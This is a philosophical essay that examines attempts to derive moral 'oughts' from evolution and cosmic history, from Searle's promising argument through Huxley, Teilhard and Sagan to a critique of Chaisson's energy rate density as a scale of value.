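Searle knew that these steps needed additional premises, but he thought he could supply them without making a moral judgment. One is that Jones was speaking seriously and not, say, rehearsing a play. Another is that promising, by definition, means placing oneself under an obligation. He also assumed that nothing had since canceled or outweighed the obligation, as when Smith tells Jones to forget about the money. Searle called the promise an institutional fact, meaning one that exists only because people follow certain rules. A goal in soccer is another, since without the rules there would only be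 a ball in a net.

R. M. Hare and other critics replied that the moral premise is hidden in the institution of promising. Dueling illustrates their point. In some societies, a gentleman who was seriously insulted was obliged to challenge the offender. A historian can report that Jones was insulted and that the code of honor obliged him to fight without concluding that he *ought* to have fought, because she may think the code was stupid. Likewise, to reach Searle's conclusion in a sense that should move Jones, we have to accept the institution of promising as well as describe it.

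Searle could insist that anyone who says Jones promised has already accepted that Jones has an obligation, because to promise is to undertake an obligation. But a person can understand a practice as its participants do without being committed to it. Bernard Williams describes an observer who learns to apply another society's moral words correctly, and can even predict how its members will use them in new cases, without sharing the values behind them. He can agree that what they say is true and still not use the words to guide his own life. The historian can speak of obligations under the code of honor in the same way.

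The critics seem to be right, although most of us accept the premise they found. People are much better off when they can rely on one another's promises, and someone who takes advantage of that trust treats others unfairly. These are good reasons to support the institution of promising, and nobody has comparable reasons to support dueling. Even if Searle was right, his method would not help a trend-to-value argument, because he derived an obligation from an act by which a person deliberately binds himself, and evolutionary descent involves no such act.

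### Thunder and lightning

Robert Richards, a historian and philosopher of science at the University of Chicago, tried to get an "ought" from evolution itself. In "A Defense of Evolutionary Ethics" (1986), he argued that natural selection had made human beings altruistic, because families and small groups whose members looked after one another did better than those whose members did not. His argument goes roughly like this:

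1. Evolution has formed human beings so that they are moved to act for the good of their community.
2. To act from that motive is what we mean by acting morally.
3. So human beings ought to act for the good of their community.

Richards defended this step from "is" to "ought" by comparing it with an inference about the weather. Someone who sees lightning may conclude that thunder ought to follow. Her premises are facts about lightning and how it causes thunder, and nobody accuses her of a fallacy. Richards thought that in both cases "ought" indicates what a set of causes requires, so that just as lightning requires thunder, the evolved constitution of human beings requires them to act for the common good.

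But "thunder ought to follow" is a prediction. It means that we should expect thunder, given what we know. If none comes, we conclude that we were wrong about the storm. We don't withdraw a moral "ought" when someone fails to act on it. If a man lets his neighbor starve when he could easily have fed her, we still say that he ought to have helped, and that he did wrong. If Richards's conclusion were a prediction, every selfish person would count as evidence against it, and none of them would have done wrong by being selfish.

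The weather comparison also proves too much. We can expect male langurs to kill their rivals' infants, so in the predictive sense they ought to. Humans have also evolved tendencies to spite and revenge, and we can predict that people will sometimes act on them. Richards would answer that only altruism fits his second premise, which says what acting morally is. That is true, but then the premise that separates the impulses we should follow from those we should resist does not come from evolution. It is either a definition, which invites Moore's objection, or the moral principle that we ought to promote the good of our community. Many people would accept that principle, and it would be no weaker if altruism had a different origin.

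Richards might strengthen his argument by saying that most people already want their community to do well. Curry gives the example of a traveler who wants to get to Grand Central Station and so ought to take the Number 4 train if it goes there. Perhaps a person who cares about her neighbors ought to help them in the same sense. But this "ought" depends on what a person wants, so it does not apply to someone who has no such desire. It may not settle what even a caring person should do, because she wants other things too. Bernard Williams argued that no list of facts about a person's desires entails what she should do, all things considered, because she still has to judge what matters most on this occasion. For example, a woman who loves her town but also wants to sleep cannot work out from the history of those desires whether to get up for the volunteer fire brigade.

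The difference between prediction and obligation matters whenever someone claims to derive an "ought" from natural science. Guillaume Verdon, a founder of effective accelerationism, claims to derive one from thermodynamics. Physics gives us good reasons for many predictions.

### Supplying the missing premise

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds Hume's gap in Darwin as well as in Spencer. It constructs an argument that Darwin could have accepted: a child is starving, the parents cannot feed it, and they are very unhappy, so other people ought to provide food. This goes from "is" to "ought" as directly as the encyclopedia's version of Spencer's argument against helping a starving man.

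Few readers will think the two arguments equally bad, so the gap cannot be what makes Spencer's objectionable. Adding a moral premise closes the gap and makes each argument valid. In the child's case, the premise might be that people ought to prevent great suffering when they can do so with little sacrifice. In Spencer's, it would have to be something like "we ought not to interfere when natural selection eliminates someone". The premise about suffering is believable, but the one about natural selection is not, because it implies that we ought not to set a broken leg.

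Edward O. Wilson also left out a premise when he argued that, because our genes came from a common pool and will return to one, we ought not to do anything that imperils the human gene pool. The philosopher Peter Singer pointed out that Wilson needed a further premise, that we ought not to endanger the long-term survival of our genes, and claimed that no science could ever discover such a premise. Curry replies that Singer's claim does not follow from Wilson's omission, since someone might still find a way to support the missing premise.

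Anyone who holds that the survival of human genes takes priority over everything else will have to answer moral objections. On this view, a government ought to force some people to have children and forbid others to if doing so would slightly improve the long-term prospects of human genes. Wilson could accept that result, or he could say that people's freedom sometimes matters more than their genes. Either way, he would need reasons for his ranking, and the common origin of our genes would not provide them.

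## The idea that evolution is becoming conscious of itself

Wilson tried to derive a duty from the history of our genes. Other writers have tried to derive one from the history of the whole universe, and their argument usually has four steps:

1. Over billions of years, matter gave rise to life, and some living things developed minds.
2. Through these minds, the universe is becoming aware of itself.
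3. This is what the whole process was for.
4. So we ought to carry it on.

Only line 1 is a scientific finding. Line 3 and the unstated assumption that we should serve the purpose it mentions together serve as a bridge premise. Readers can easily miss this because the argument is told as a story, so its conclusion looks like the next event. Someone who has read about a violinist's twenty years of practice wants her to give the concert, which makes sense because she practiced in order to perform. A history that runs from gas clouds to astronomers can produce a similar wish, even though the gas clouds had no goal.

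### Julian Huxley's reply to his grandfather

The English biologist Julian Huxley (1887–1975) gave the Romanes Lecture in 1943, fifty years after his grandfather T. H. Huxley had used the same lecture to argue that morality opposes the cosmic process. *Touchstone for ethics, 1893-1943* (Huxley and Huxley, 1947) contains both lectures. Julian rejected this opposition, much as Dewey had. He divided evolution into three phases: the slow change of lifeless matter, the evolution of living things by natural selection, and human history, when people pass on ideas and customs by teaching. On this view, moral progress is a continuation of evolution by newer means.

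Huxley used psychoanalysis to explain conscience. A small child sometimes rages against the mother it also loves, and he thought the resulting guilt forms the core of the later conscience. That might explain why duty feels absolute even to people who disagree about what their duties are. It also means that the feeling cannot show which duties are genuine, so Huxley looked to the direction of evolution for a standard.

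Huxley knew that evolution had gone in many directions. One led to higher levels of organization and new kinds of experience, and ended in human beings, who value some of these experiences for their own sake. He called this "the most desirable direction of evolution" rather than its purpose, because he wanted to keep the word "purpose" for conscious aims, and he concluded that it is right to promote it. In practice this meant realizing new possibilities, respecting individuals and encouraging their development, and organizing society so that both could continue.

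The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad reviewed the lecture in *Mind* in 1944. Like Moore, he granted that knowing about evolution can help people work out which actions will have good results, but denied that it can show which results are good in themselves.

Broad's criticism applies to the word "desirable". The ancestors of tapeworms lost their guts as they adapted to living in other animals' intestines, which is as real a direction of evolution as the growth of the human brain. If Huxley said that the human direction is better because it leads to knowledge, art and affection, most people would agree, but he would be judging evolution by those goods, not learning from evolution that they are good. The same direction also made new evils possible, as Huxley's audience had reason to know in 1943, during the Second World War. Planning a massacre requires the ability to form concepts, just as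 mathematics does.

### Progress as control of the environment

Huxley believed that biologists could at least identify progress without relying on their own values. In *Evolution: The Modern Synthesis* (1942), he counted a change as progressive if it gave organisms more control over their environment and more independence of it. A mammal, for example, can stay active on a night that leaves a lizard too cold to move. This criterion is clearer than Spencer's talk of "higher" conduct. Huxley thought most lineages had specialized into dead ends and that only the human line could still progress.

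His brother, the novelist Aldous Huxley (1947), argued in *Reflections on Progress* that the record looks patchy by this standard. He pointed out that some primitive forms have survived almost unchanged since life began. Single-celled organisms depend almost totally on their surroundings, yet they may well outlive us. Other lineages progressed for a long time and then went backward.

The criterion also combines control over the environment with independence from it, although one can increase while the other decreases. A mammal is less dependent on the weather than a lizard of the same weight, but it burns far more food and so depends more heavily on its next meal. City dwellers control their surroundings far more than foragers do, but most would be in trouble within a week if deliveries stopped. Huxley had no rule for weighing a gain in control against a loss of independence.

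George Gaylord Simpson, the American paleontologist, examined a longer list of possible criteria in *The Meaning of Evolution* (1949), including dominance, structural complexity, spread into new environments and control over them. He found that each picks out different groups at different times, and that none yields a single line of progress through the history of life. The horse fossils he studied, for example, showed a branching family rather than the single line that textbooks used to draw, in which horses steadily grew larger and lost toes. Some branches went on browsing leaves while others took to grass, and several kept three toes until they died out. Simpson allowed that we may measure progress by closeness to ourselves, provided we admit that we chose the measure. He described man as the product of a process that "did not have him in mind". The historian John Greene, quoted in *Evolutionary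 Ethics in the Twentieth Century* (2010), likened Julian Huxley to Spencer, and likened Simpson in some ways to T. H. Huxley.

The most capable organisms alive today are far more capable than any that lived a billion years ago, and Julian Huxley could answer that his argument needed only this, not evolution along a single line. But this is weak evidence of a drive toward capability, because life began with very simple organisms, which had little room to become simpler. As the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould later argued, the maximum complexity of life would tend to rise even if each lineage were as likely to lose complexity as to gain it.

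### The managing director

By 1957 Huxley was less careful about purpose. He began his essay of that year, *Transhumanism*, by stating that after a thousand million years of evolution the universe is becoming conscious of itself in a few human beings. He thought modern knowledge had defined our "responsibility and destiny", which is to realize the world's potentialities as fully as possible. He compared man to someone suddenly made "managing director of the biggest business of all, the business of evolution" without being asked whether he wanted the job. Man could not refuse it, Huxley argued, because whatever he did would shape the future of life on Earth.

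A managing director has owners who can tell him what the business is for and dismiss him if he ruins it. Evolution has no owners, so the comparison shows only that human beings have great power over other living things, not how they should use it.

The instruction to "realize the world's potentialities" also gives little guidance. The world has the potential for plague and torture, and many harmless possibilities exclude one another, since a valley cannot be both a meadow and a reservoir, so someone has to choose among them. Huxley did so by adding what he called new premises. He held that beauty is indispensable, so that ugly towns are immoral, and that understanding and enjoyment are ends in themselves. These ideas are attractive, but their appeal does not depend on the history of evolution.

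Another of Huxley's premises was that we must aim at the quality of people, not mere quantity, and he wanted a concerted population policy to achieve this. He was a committed eugenicist who became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. His grandfather had rejected the selective breeding of people, partly because he trusted nobody to choose. A person who believes he has a cosmic mandate to direct evolution may find such doubts easier to overcome.

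### Teilhard and the Omega Point

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit and paleontologist, worked for many years in China, where he helped study the Peking Man site. His superiors would not let him publish his main book, *The Phenomenon of Man*, so it came out only after his death. Julian Huxley wrote the introduction to the 1959 English translation. Teilhard had borrowed from Huxley the remark that man is evolution become conscious of itself.

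In his hostile 1961 review of Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man*, the British biologist Peter Medawar reconstructs the book's argument largely from Teilhard's own words. Teilhard held that nothing wholly new ever appears in evolution, so since human beings are conscious, there must already have been "some sort of psyche in every corpuscle". He distinguished the "tangential" energy that physicists study from a "radial" or spiritual energy. In his view, radial energy and consciousness both increase as matter becomes more complex, and among animals this complexity appears above all in the nervous system. He concluded that evolution has a "privileged axis", which leads through the primates to us.

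Teilhard thought that when our ancestors began to reflect, the Earth acquired a new layer of thought, which surrounds the planet as living things do. He called it the noosphere, from the Greek word for mind. He expected human minds to draw closer together until they converged on the Omega Point, a supreme consciousness that would unite them without erasing their individuality. He also held that Omega already exists, and in one place he wrote of "God-Omega".

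The premise that nothing is wholly new is hard to accept as a general rule. A traffic jam is real and has its own effects, yet a single parked car contains no trace of one. Some philosophers think consciousness is a special case, because they cannot see how wholly unconscious matter could produce it. *Evolution in Action by Julian Huxley*, a review of another of Huxley's books, quotes his related belief that mind and matter are two aspects of one underlying "world substance". But even if every atom had a trace of mind, it would not follow that those traces were developing in any particular direction.

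Teilhard's evidence that evolution has a direction was the growth of brains. He had to set plants aside because they have no nervous system in which to follow the ascent, and Medawar noticed some embarrassment over insects as well. Excluding the lineages that did not grow large brains guarantees that the remaining ones did. Medawar found no scientific evidence for a privileged axis of evolution. He agreed that evolution often produces more order, in the sense that a fertilized human egg contains richer genetic instructions than a bacterium. But he refused to equate a quantity of information with a degree of consciousness, and he was surely right, since otherwise a large library would be more conscious than a small one.

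The step from there to Omega is weaker still. Even if minds have grown more powerful for half a billion years, this does not show that they are heading toward a final state. Teilhard also gives no mechanism by which billions of separate minds could become one.

Medawar thought Teilhard could be excused of dishonesty only because he had worked so hard at deceiving himself. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi was kinder. In a 1960 review, excerpted in Club Troppo's *Michael Polanyi in 1960 on Teilhard de Chardin on evolution* (2023), he praised many of the book's passages but complained that people with diametrically opposed views could read it with equal enthusiasm. Huxley's introduction illustrates this. He admired the book but could not follow its attempt to reconcile evolution with supernatural Christianity, which, as Medawar remarked, is what the book is about.

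Teilhard's confidence that the end would be good probably came from his faith. *The Significance of Teilhard de Chardin* reports a suggestion that his vision came from a boyhood intuition, not from his scientific work. It also says he believed that evolution would be complete only when the whole human race acknowledged Christ as king. A Christian may find that a worthy goal, and Moore's exception for believers in a benevolent God covers it. But that exception rests on faith, whereas Teilhard asked people to read his book "purely and simply as a scientific treatise".

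### Sagan, Kurzweil and the escalator

The astronomer Carl Sagan told the story without God to a far larger audience. In *Cosmos* (1980), he described human beings as "starstuff pondering the stars" and as the local embodiment of a cosmos that has become aware of itself. He ended the book by saying that we have an obligation to survive, which we owe partly to the cosmos "from which we spring". People owe things to their parents, but parents can be grateful or hurt. It is unclear how we could meet an obligation to the cosmos, or who would be hurt if we failed to.

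Lucas Mix argues in the journal *Zygon* (2025) that Sagan confused evolution with the development of an individual. In *Broca's Brain* (1979), Sagan compares leaving the Earth to being born. In *Cosmos*, he contrasts "reptilian" aggression with "mammalian" affection, using a theory of layered brain evolution that biologists no longer accept. He also asks readers to choose between nuclear war and the stars. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), he treats the present as our technological adolescence. He also plots the top speed of human transport from the stagecoach to the Voyager spacecraft, and infers that we may approach the speed of light within a few centuries.

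A child's development follows a path that her genes and upbringing largely set, and it is a misfortune if she never reaches adulthood. Mix points out that species have no such path. They branch in various directions as chance and local conditions allow, and a species that stays as it is has not failed to grow up. He adds that if species did develop as individuals do, we should also expect them to grow old and die, which is not what Sagan wanted. Mix shares Sagan's enthusiasm for space travel and objects only to the claim that biology has shown it to be our proper goal.

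The American inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the idea to machines. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) divides history into six epochs, somewhat like the thresholds of complexity in Big History. They run from physics and chemistry through brains and technology to a last epoch in which intelligence spreads from the Earth and the universe "wakes up". Kurzweil wrote that evolution moves toward greater knowledge, beauty and love. But evolution also produced wasps whose larvae eat caterpillars alive, so he seems to have listed only the products he admires. The image of waking up also depends on the machines being conscious. If they were not, filling a galaxy with them would add computation without adding any awareness.

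The English philosopher Mary Midgley called the picture these writers share the "escalator fallacy" and attacked it in her book *Evolution as a Religion* (1985). As quoted in Books and Culture, she defined it as the belief that evolution is "a steady, linear upward movement". In an article with the same main title, she considers scientists' predictions of a future superhuman, "Omega Man". She argues that these predictions assume an endless escalator, which is incompatible with Darwin's methods, and that the forecasters offer no separate argument for it. She thought they were meeting real spiritual needs in an illegitimate way.

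Midgley dedicated the book to the memory of Darwin, "Who Did Not Say These Things". The philosopher Anthony O'Hear (2020), in *Evolution as a Religion*, criticizes her attempt to clear Darwin of such views, and Darwin did sometimes say similar things. Near the end of *On the Origin of Species*, he predicted that bodily and mental endowments "will tend to progress towards perfection". But Midgley's objection does not depend on what Darwin said, because natural selection does not guarantee progress.

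### From conscious parts to a cosmic aim

Human beings are part of the universe, and some of them know a fair amount about it, so part of the universe knows something about other parts. It does not follow that the universe as a whole knows anything, just as a hotel is not awake when one of its guests is. The
phrase "the universe knows itself" is misleading because it suggests a single knower as large as the universe.

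A defender might reply that we often credit a whole with what only a part of it does. We say a woman sees a bus coming, although only her eyes and brain are involved. But what her eyes detect affects the rest of her, and her legs take her back to the curb. The Andromeda galaxy does not benefit in this way from what astronomers learn about it.

Even if the universe were aware of itself, it might not want anything. If the aims of its conscious parts count as its own, then its aims conflict, since it wants both players to win every game of chess. Nor could these aims have directed the process that produced the first minds, because they did not exist before there were minds.

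Biologists say that a heart is *for* pumping blood, without supposing that anyone designed it. They mean roughly that animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood and so helped them survive and reproduce. The universe would be for producing minds in the same sense only if it had a comparable history, in which universes that produced minds left more descendants than universes that did not, and nobody has evidence of such a history. A theist can say that God made the universe to produce minds, which gives "for" a clear meaning, but the fossil record does not establish what God intended.

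Even if evolution had a purpose, it would not settle what we ought to do. Suppose a couple have a daughter so that someone will take over their bakery. She may owe them some consideration, but she does nothing wrong by becoming a dentist. If her parents' purpose does not decide how she should live, a purpose that nobody had can hardly decide it for everyone.

### Responsibility without a cosmic purpose

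Huxley's 1957 essay contains a better argument. He observed that human beings are already determining the future direction of life on Earth, whether or not they want to or are aware of it. They clear forests, move species between continents and change the climate. As far as anyone knows, they are also the only creatures on Earth that can foresee such effects over centuries and ask whether they are acceptable. If people who know they can greatly help or harm others ought to take that into account, then human beings ought to take responsibility for the future.

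This argument's moral premise is the one about helping and harming, and it does not refer to where history is heading. A hiker who takes a wrong turn and finds a child drowning in a pond ought to pull her out, even if he doesn't believe that the path was leading him there. Human beings would have the same responsibility if they had come about by a fluke, or if the last billion years had been one long decline.

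The argument also doesn't imply that we should carry evolution on. The kakapo, a flightless parrot from New Zealand, evolved without mammalian predators and is nearly helpless against the cats and stoats that people brought with them. Conservationists keep it alive on islands cleared of predators. This works against natural selection as it now operates in New Zealand, and it is taking responsibility in the sense that Huxley's better argument requires. Knowledge of evolution helps conservationists do this well, but they protect the bird because they think it is worth having.

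Responsibility gives us a reason to want beings like ourselves to survive, since no other animal could deflect an asteroid. People who value conscious experience for its own sake, which the AI writer Daniel Faggella compares to a flame, have a further reason. Both reasons hold even if the universe has no purpose of producing minds, and the second may then be more pressing. Huxley thought it extremely unlikely that any other animal would develop conceptual thought if humanity died out. If he was right, and nothing steers evolution toward minds, we cannot count on evolution to replace ours.

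## Energy rate density and Big History as a scale of value

Julian Huxley hoped that biologists could identify progress without relying on their own values, but Simpson found that different criteria pick out different animals. The American astrophysicist Eric Chaisson has since proposed a criterion that is easier to measure and covers stars and machines as well as animals. This criterion, energy rate density, is the energy that flows through a system each second, divided by the system's mass. It is low for galaxies, higher for plants and animals, and higher still for human society, which is roughly the order in which these things appeared. Chaisson presents it as a measure of complexity, but a reader who already thinks that complex things are better than simple ones may also take it as a measure of value, and conclude that the universe has been improving for about fourteen billion years.

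### Power divided by mass

Energy per second is power, so the formula is

Φ = P / M

where P is the system's power in ergs per second and M is its mass in grams. An erg is a tiny amount of energy. A one-watt lamp uses ten million of them every second.

In *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver* (2011), Chaisson explains that he divides energy flow by mass because stars handle vastly more energy than anything alive on Earth. A ranking by power alone would put every star above every animal, and he thinks living things are more complex. For a similar reason, Spencer multiplied the length of life by its "breadth", so that the oyster would rank below the cuttlefish.

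The Sun gives off about 4 × 10³³ ergs per second and has a mass of about 2 × 10³³ grams:

4 × 10³³ ÷ 2 × 10³³ = 2 erg/s/g

For an adult human brain, the figures come from Chaisson (2014), in *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*. It runs on about 20 watts, or 2 × 10⁸ ergs per second, and weighs about 1,350 grams:

2 × 10⁸ ÷ 1,350 ≈ 150,000 erg/s/g

Gram for gram, a brain therefore uses about 75,000 times as much energy as the Sun. These are the main values in the two papers:

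| System | Energy rate density (erg/s/g) | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Milky Way galaxy | 0.5, later about 0.1 | 2011, 2014 |
| Sun | 2 | 2011, 2014 |
| Plants, on average | 900 | 2011 |
| Human body | 20,000 | 2014 |
| Animals, on average | 40,000 | 2011 |
| Human brain | 150,000 | 2014 |
| Human society | 500,000 | 2011, 2014 |

The later figure for the galaxy includes its dark matter, which adds mass but gives off little or no light. Chaisson treats all the values as estimates with many exceptions and cares more about the upward trend than about any single value.

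He has a physical reason for expecting the trend. An ordered system needs a supply of energy to stay ordered. A star without fusion collapses, and a person who stops eating dies. A system with more parts and activities to maintain plausibly needs more energy per gram.

The value for society depends on which mass one counts. In 2014, about 7.3 billion people used about 19 trillion watts. At an average of 50 kilograms each, the result is about 500,000 erg/s/g. This counts the mass of the people but not of their buildings, roads and vehicles. Chaisson compares the omission to leaving out a person's clothes when calculating the value for her body. But clothes use none of the body's energy. A human body runs on about 130 watts, whereas society uses about 2,600 watts per person, so some 95 percent of the energy flows through furnaces, engines and appliances whose mass he leaves out. Elhacham and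 colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2020 that human-made objects weigh about 1.1 trillion metric tons. Including them lowers society's value to about 170, less than a fifth of the value for plants. Either choice is defensible, but society ranks highest only if the mass of its machines is excluded.

### One story from the Big Bang to the power station

Big History is the study of the past of the universe, the Earth, life and humanity as a single subject. The historian David Christian, who named it, divides this past into eight "thresholds" at which something more complex appeared: the universe, the first stars, the heavier chemical elements, the Earth and the solar system, life, human beings who build up knowledge by sharing it, farming, and the modern industrial world. At each threshold, existing ingredients combined under suitable conditions into something with new properties. For example,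 dying stars made the carbon and oxygen that living cells need.

Fred Spier, who taught Big History in Amsterdam, explains it mainly in terms of energy. In a passage reprinted in P2P Foundation's *Power Density*, he summarizes the modern view as "complexity emerges when energy flows through matter" and cites Chaisson's figures as evidence. He also stresses that complex things need Goldilocks circumstances, his term for conditions that are neither too hot nor too cold, and neither too dense nor too thin.

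Chaisson's numbers let a historian ask of both a star and a village where its energy comes from and what happens when the supply fails. They also put different periods of human history on a common scale. Chaisson estimates about 40,000 erg/s/g for hunter-gatherers who used fire, 100,000 for early farmers with draft animals, 300,000 for the first industrial societies, and 2 million for the United States today. These estimates are informative as economic history, because a family that can use an ox or a steam engine can do things that a family relying on its own muscles cannot.

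### What the authors say about worth

To get from this history to a conclusion about value, someone would have to argue roughly as follows:

1. Over the history of the universe, systems with higher and higher energy rate densities have appeared.
2. Energy rate density measures complexity.
3. More complex things are better.
4. So the universe has been improving, and we ought to help it continue.

Chaisson defends the first two lines but does not assert the third, which is the bridge premise. He writes, "No purpose or plan is evident in the observed rise of universal complexity". He also sees no obvious progress in it, and he calls cosmic evolution "an aimless, meandering process". He denies that the measure tracks intelligence.

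His wording is sometimes less careful. He notes that the human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but takes 20 to 25 percent of its energy, and says this testifies to the "disproportionate amount of worth Nature invested" in it. Large brains must have led to enough additional surviving offspring to make up for the energy they use, or selection would have reduced them. A peacock's tail is also a burden, and presumably made up for it by attracting peahens. In neither case did anyone judge that the organ was worth having.

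In the 2011 paper, Chaisson writes of "social progress, unapologetically expressed in terms of energy consumption". A few paragraphs later he says this progress has improved people's health, education and welfare. If that is why it counts as progress, then energy is valuable as a means, and his standard is how well people live. But energy use can rise without people living better. Early farmers used more energy than the foragers before them, yet archaeologists have found that many of them were shorter and sicker.

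Chaisson went furthest toward giving advice in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014). He suggests that the study of cosmic evolution may offer humanity "some guidance", and that rising energy use per person may be "a cultural imperative if the human species is to survive". The second remark is conditional. He has in mind needs such as cooling homes and moving cities away from rising seas, which anyone who wants people to survive has a reason to meet.

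In the same paper, Chaisson warns of the danger of rising energy use. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, whether or not burning fuel also adds carbon dioxide to the air. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. The heat a surface radiates increases with the fourth power of its temperature, so about 4 percent more heat, or 4,800 trillion watts, would raise the average surface temperature by about 3 °C, from 288 to 291 kelvins. If people's use of non-renewable energy grew by 2 percent a year from 19 trillion watts, it would reach that level after eight doublings, in about 280 years. A person who valued energy rate density for its own sake would have to count this growth as an improvement, at least until the heat began to kill people.

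It also seems inevitable to him that new forms of complexity will emerge, some of them perhaps "supplanting humanity and its tools as the most complex systems known". He compares this to how people took precedence over plants and reptiles. He presents this as a likely outcome and does not say that anyone should welcome it or bring it about.

Christian is similarly restrained. In a 2011 TED talk he told his audience that they needed to understand why complexity means "vulnerability and fragility", which is a reason to be careful rather than to increase complexity. By contrast, the philosopher Clément Vidal and the computer scientist Jean-Paul Delahaye have proposed organized complexity as an intrinsic value that any intelligent being should preserve and increase. However, they measure it by the computation needed to produce a thing from its shortest description, not by energy.

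### A hair dryer, a chip and a bacterium

If energy rate density measured value, we could find out what matters with a power meter and a kitchen scale. A typical hair dryer uses 1,500 watts, or 1.5 × 10¹⁰ ergs per second, and weighs about 500 grams:

1.5 × 10¹⁰ ÷ 500 = 3 × 10⁷ erg/s/g

A hair dryer's energy rate density is 200 times that of a human brain and 60 times that of human society. Yet nobody would save a hair dryer from a burning house instead of a person.

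The result would probably not trouble Chaisson, since he is talking about complexity. He gives jet aircraft a value of about ten million and asks why any machine, "including vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers", should be less complex than we are. He points out that machines can do things our bodies cannot. But a hair dryer consists of a fan, a motor, a heating wire and a few switches, while a brain has tens of billions of nerve cells. Most people would reject the measure rather than accept that a hair dryer is more complex than a brain.

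Computer chips score higher still. Solis (2023), in *Reexamining "Free Energy Rate Density" as a Complexity Metric*, reports that Chaisson's 2001 book *Cosmic Evolution* gives 10¹¹ erg/s/g for the Pentium II, a chip found in home computers of the late 1990s, and concludes that such chips are more complex than brains. The sum for a more recent AI chip is easy to do. Nvidia rates its H100, introduced in 2022, at up to 700 watts. The main piece of silicon has an area of 814 square millimeters, and if it is as thick as a standard wafer it weighs about 1.5 grams:

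7 × 10⁹ ÷ 1.5 ≈ 5 × 10⁹ erg/s/g

That is about 30,000 times the value for a brain. If we include the chip's circuit board and heat sink, for a total mass of perhaps two kilograms, the value drops to 3.5 million, below the hair dryer's.

A chip's energy rate density does not support the claim that AI systems matter morally. A heating wire with the same mass and power would get the same score without computing anything. If engineers ran the same program on half the power, the chip's score would halve, although the program would be no less intelligent. Solis makes the related criticism that Chaisson defines the measure in terms of free energy but in practice mostly uses total energy, which includes what the system wastes. An efficient system can therefore look simpler than a wasteful one.

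Living things also provide counterexamples. According to Solis, Chaisson's book gives about a million erg/s/g for the gut bacterium *E. coli* and about ten million, or one watt per gram, for the soil bacterium *Azotobacter*. A mass of *Azotobacter* as heavy as a human brain would therefore use about 1,350 watts, nearly as much as the hair dryer, while the brain uses 20.

Chaisson suggests that *Azotobacter* scores so high because it is active only part of the time, lying dormant through lean periods. He adds that small organisms have a large surface area for their volume, and that a single cell must carry out all the functions of life by itself. Solis replies that *E. coli* has no such dormant state, and that plants, which score much lower, can also lie dormant for long periods as seeds.

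Bacteria also cast doubt on the upward trend. Chaisson's main graph plots the systems on the path that led to humankind by the date each first appeared. Nobody can measure the metabolism of bacteria that lived three billion years ago. But if some of them grew as fast as *E. coli* does now, living things reached their highest energy rate densities near the beginning of life's history, and the graph rises partly because it leaves those bacteria out.

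### Comparing like with like

A defender may say these comparisons are unfair. Chaisson insists that we compare animals in the same state, since a horse uses about sixty times as much energy at full gallop as at rest. Spier goes further and distinguishes complexity that arises in nature from the artificial complexity of things people make, so on his view a hair dryer doesn't belong on the same scale as a brain.

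Even comparisons between similar things give strange results when we treat them as rankings of value. A mouse's body scores about 40,000 and a human body about 20,000, mostly because small mammals use more energy per gram than large ones. The human heart runs on about 15 watts and weighs about 300 grams, so it scores about 500,000, over three times the brain's score. North Americans use about 12 kilowatts each and Africans about half a kilowatt, so the scale leads to the absurd conclusion that North American society is worth 24 times as much as African society.

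The defender could narrow the comparison again, perhaps to organs that think or animals of equal size. But she needs a reason for choosing those categories, and power and mass do not provide one. If she excludes machines because people made them, she assumes that origins matter, which Chaisson rejects because he regards people and their machines as parts of nature like any other. If she allows comparisons only within a category, she can no longer use the series from galaxies through plants to people, which made the measure interesting.

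She might instead dismiss the awkward cases as outliers. Chaisson rightly says that any general trend in nature will have exceptions. But to call a bacterium an exception, we must already know that it is less complex than a brain, so we need some other way to judge complexity. Solis, a physician, compares this to testing for heart attacks. Doctors check a new test against electrocardiograms and established blood tests before they trust it, but Chaisson often infers that a thing is complex from its energy rate density alone. He could check it against many other measures. The physicist Seth Lloyd has listed more than forty, and he had not come across energy rate density until Solis told him about it.

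### Optimal ranges

Chaisson's better reply to anyone who thinks he wants as much energy as possible is that every complex system works only within a range of energy flow. A plant, for example, dies if it gets too little energy, as in the dark, or too much, as in a fire. A massive star reaches about 4,000 erg/s/g late in its life, when it is fusing oxygen, and then explodes. In the 2011 paper he contrasts this view with the biologist Alfred Lotka's proposal that evolution maximizes the total flow of energy through living systems, and says that his own data do not support such a principle.

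Because Chaisson holds that energy use has an optimal range, he is not committed to the view that a brain would be better if it used ten times as much power, which would fatally overheat it. But the range differs from one system to another. We can use it to judge whether a brain is getting too little energy, but not whether a brain is worth more than a hair dryer, since a hair dryer running at 1,500 watts is well within its own range.

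"Optimal" here also means optimal for keeping the system going, and whether that is good depends on the system. A tumor thrives within a certain range of energy flow, and a doctor tries to push it out of that range by cutting off its blood supply, while keeping the patient's healthy tissue within its own range. The physics is much the same in both cases, but the doctor treats them differently because the tumor is killing the patient.

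The Sun's future raises the same problem. In about seven billion years, when the Sun is a giant near the end of its life, its energy rate density will reach about 2,000, more than twice the present average for plants. Chaisson can say that the Sun will then be more complex than it is now, with a dense core and layers of different elements, but it would be strange to add that it will be more valuable than a forest.

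### Big History as an origin story

Christian wants Big History to serve some of the purposes of creation stories. He called the introduction to *Maps of Time* (2004) "A Modern Creation Myth?" and argued that people in modern societies often lack a shared account of where they came from and how they fit into the world. He hopes that a story based on science and common to all nations will help them deal with shared problems.

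Some historians distrust this ambition. In articles from 2014 and 2015, Ian Hesketh compared Big History with the evolutionary epics of the Victorian period, which also led readers from the formation of the stars to modern civilization. He argued that its authors turn the findings of many sciences into something like a myth, with humanity at its center. The form of the story then suggests a meaning the findings do not contain. Chaisson supports the field but also accuses big historians of "sometimes dubiously rendering humanity as central or special", and he prefers to call his own subject cosmic evolution.

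Christian could reply that every historian selects what to include. A history of France leaves out most of what happened in Brazil, and a book for human readers may reasonably explain how human beings came about. That seems right, and it answers the charge that Big History is bad history merely because it focuses on human beings. But it doesn't justify treating the thresholds as steps toward something better, because Christian chose six of the eight for leading to human beings or changing how they live. A history of bacteria would cover farming briefly, if at all, and give much more space to the time, more than two billion years ago, when microbes added oxygen to the air.

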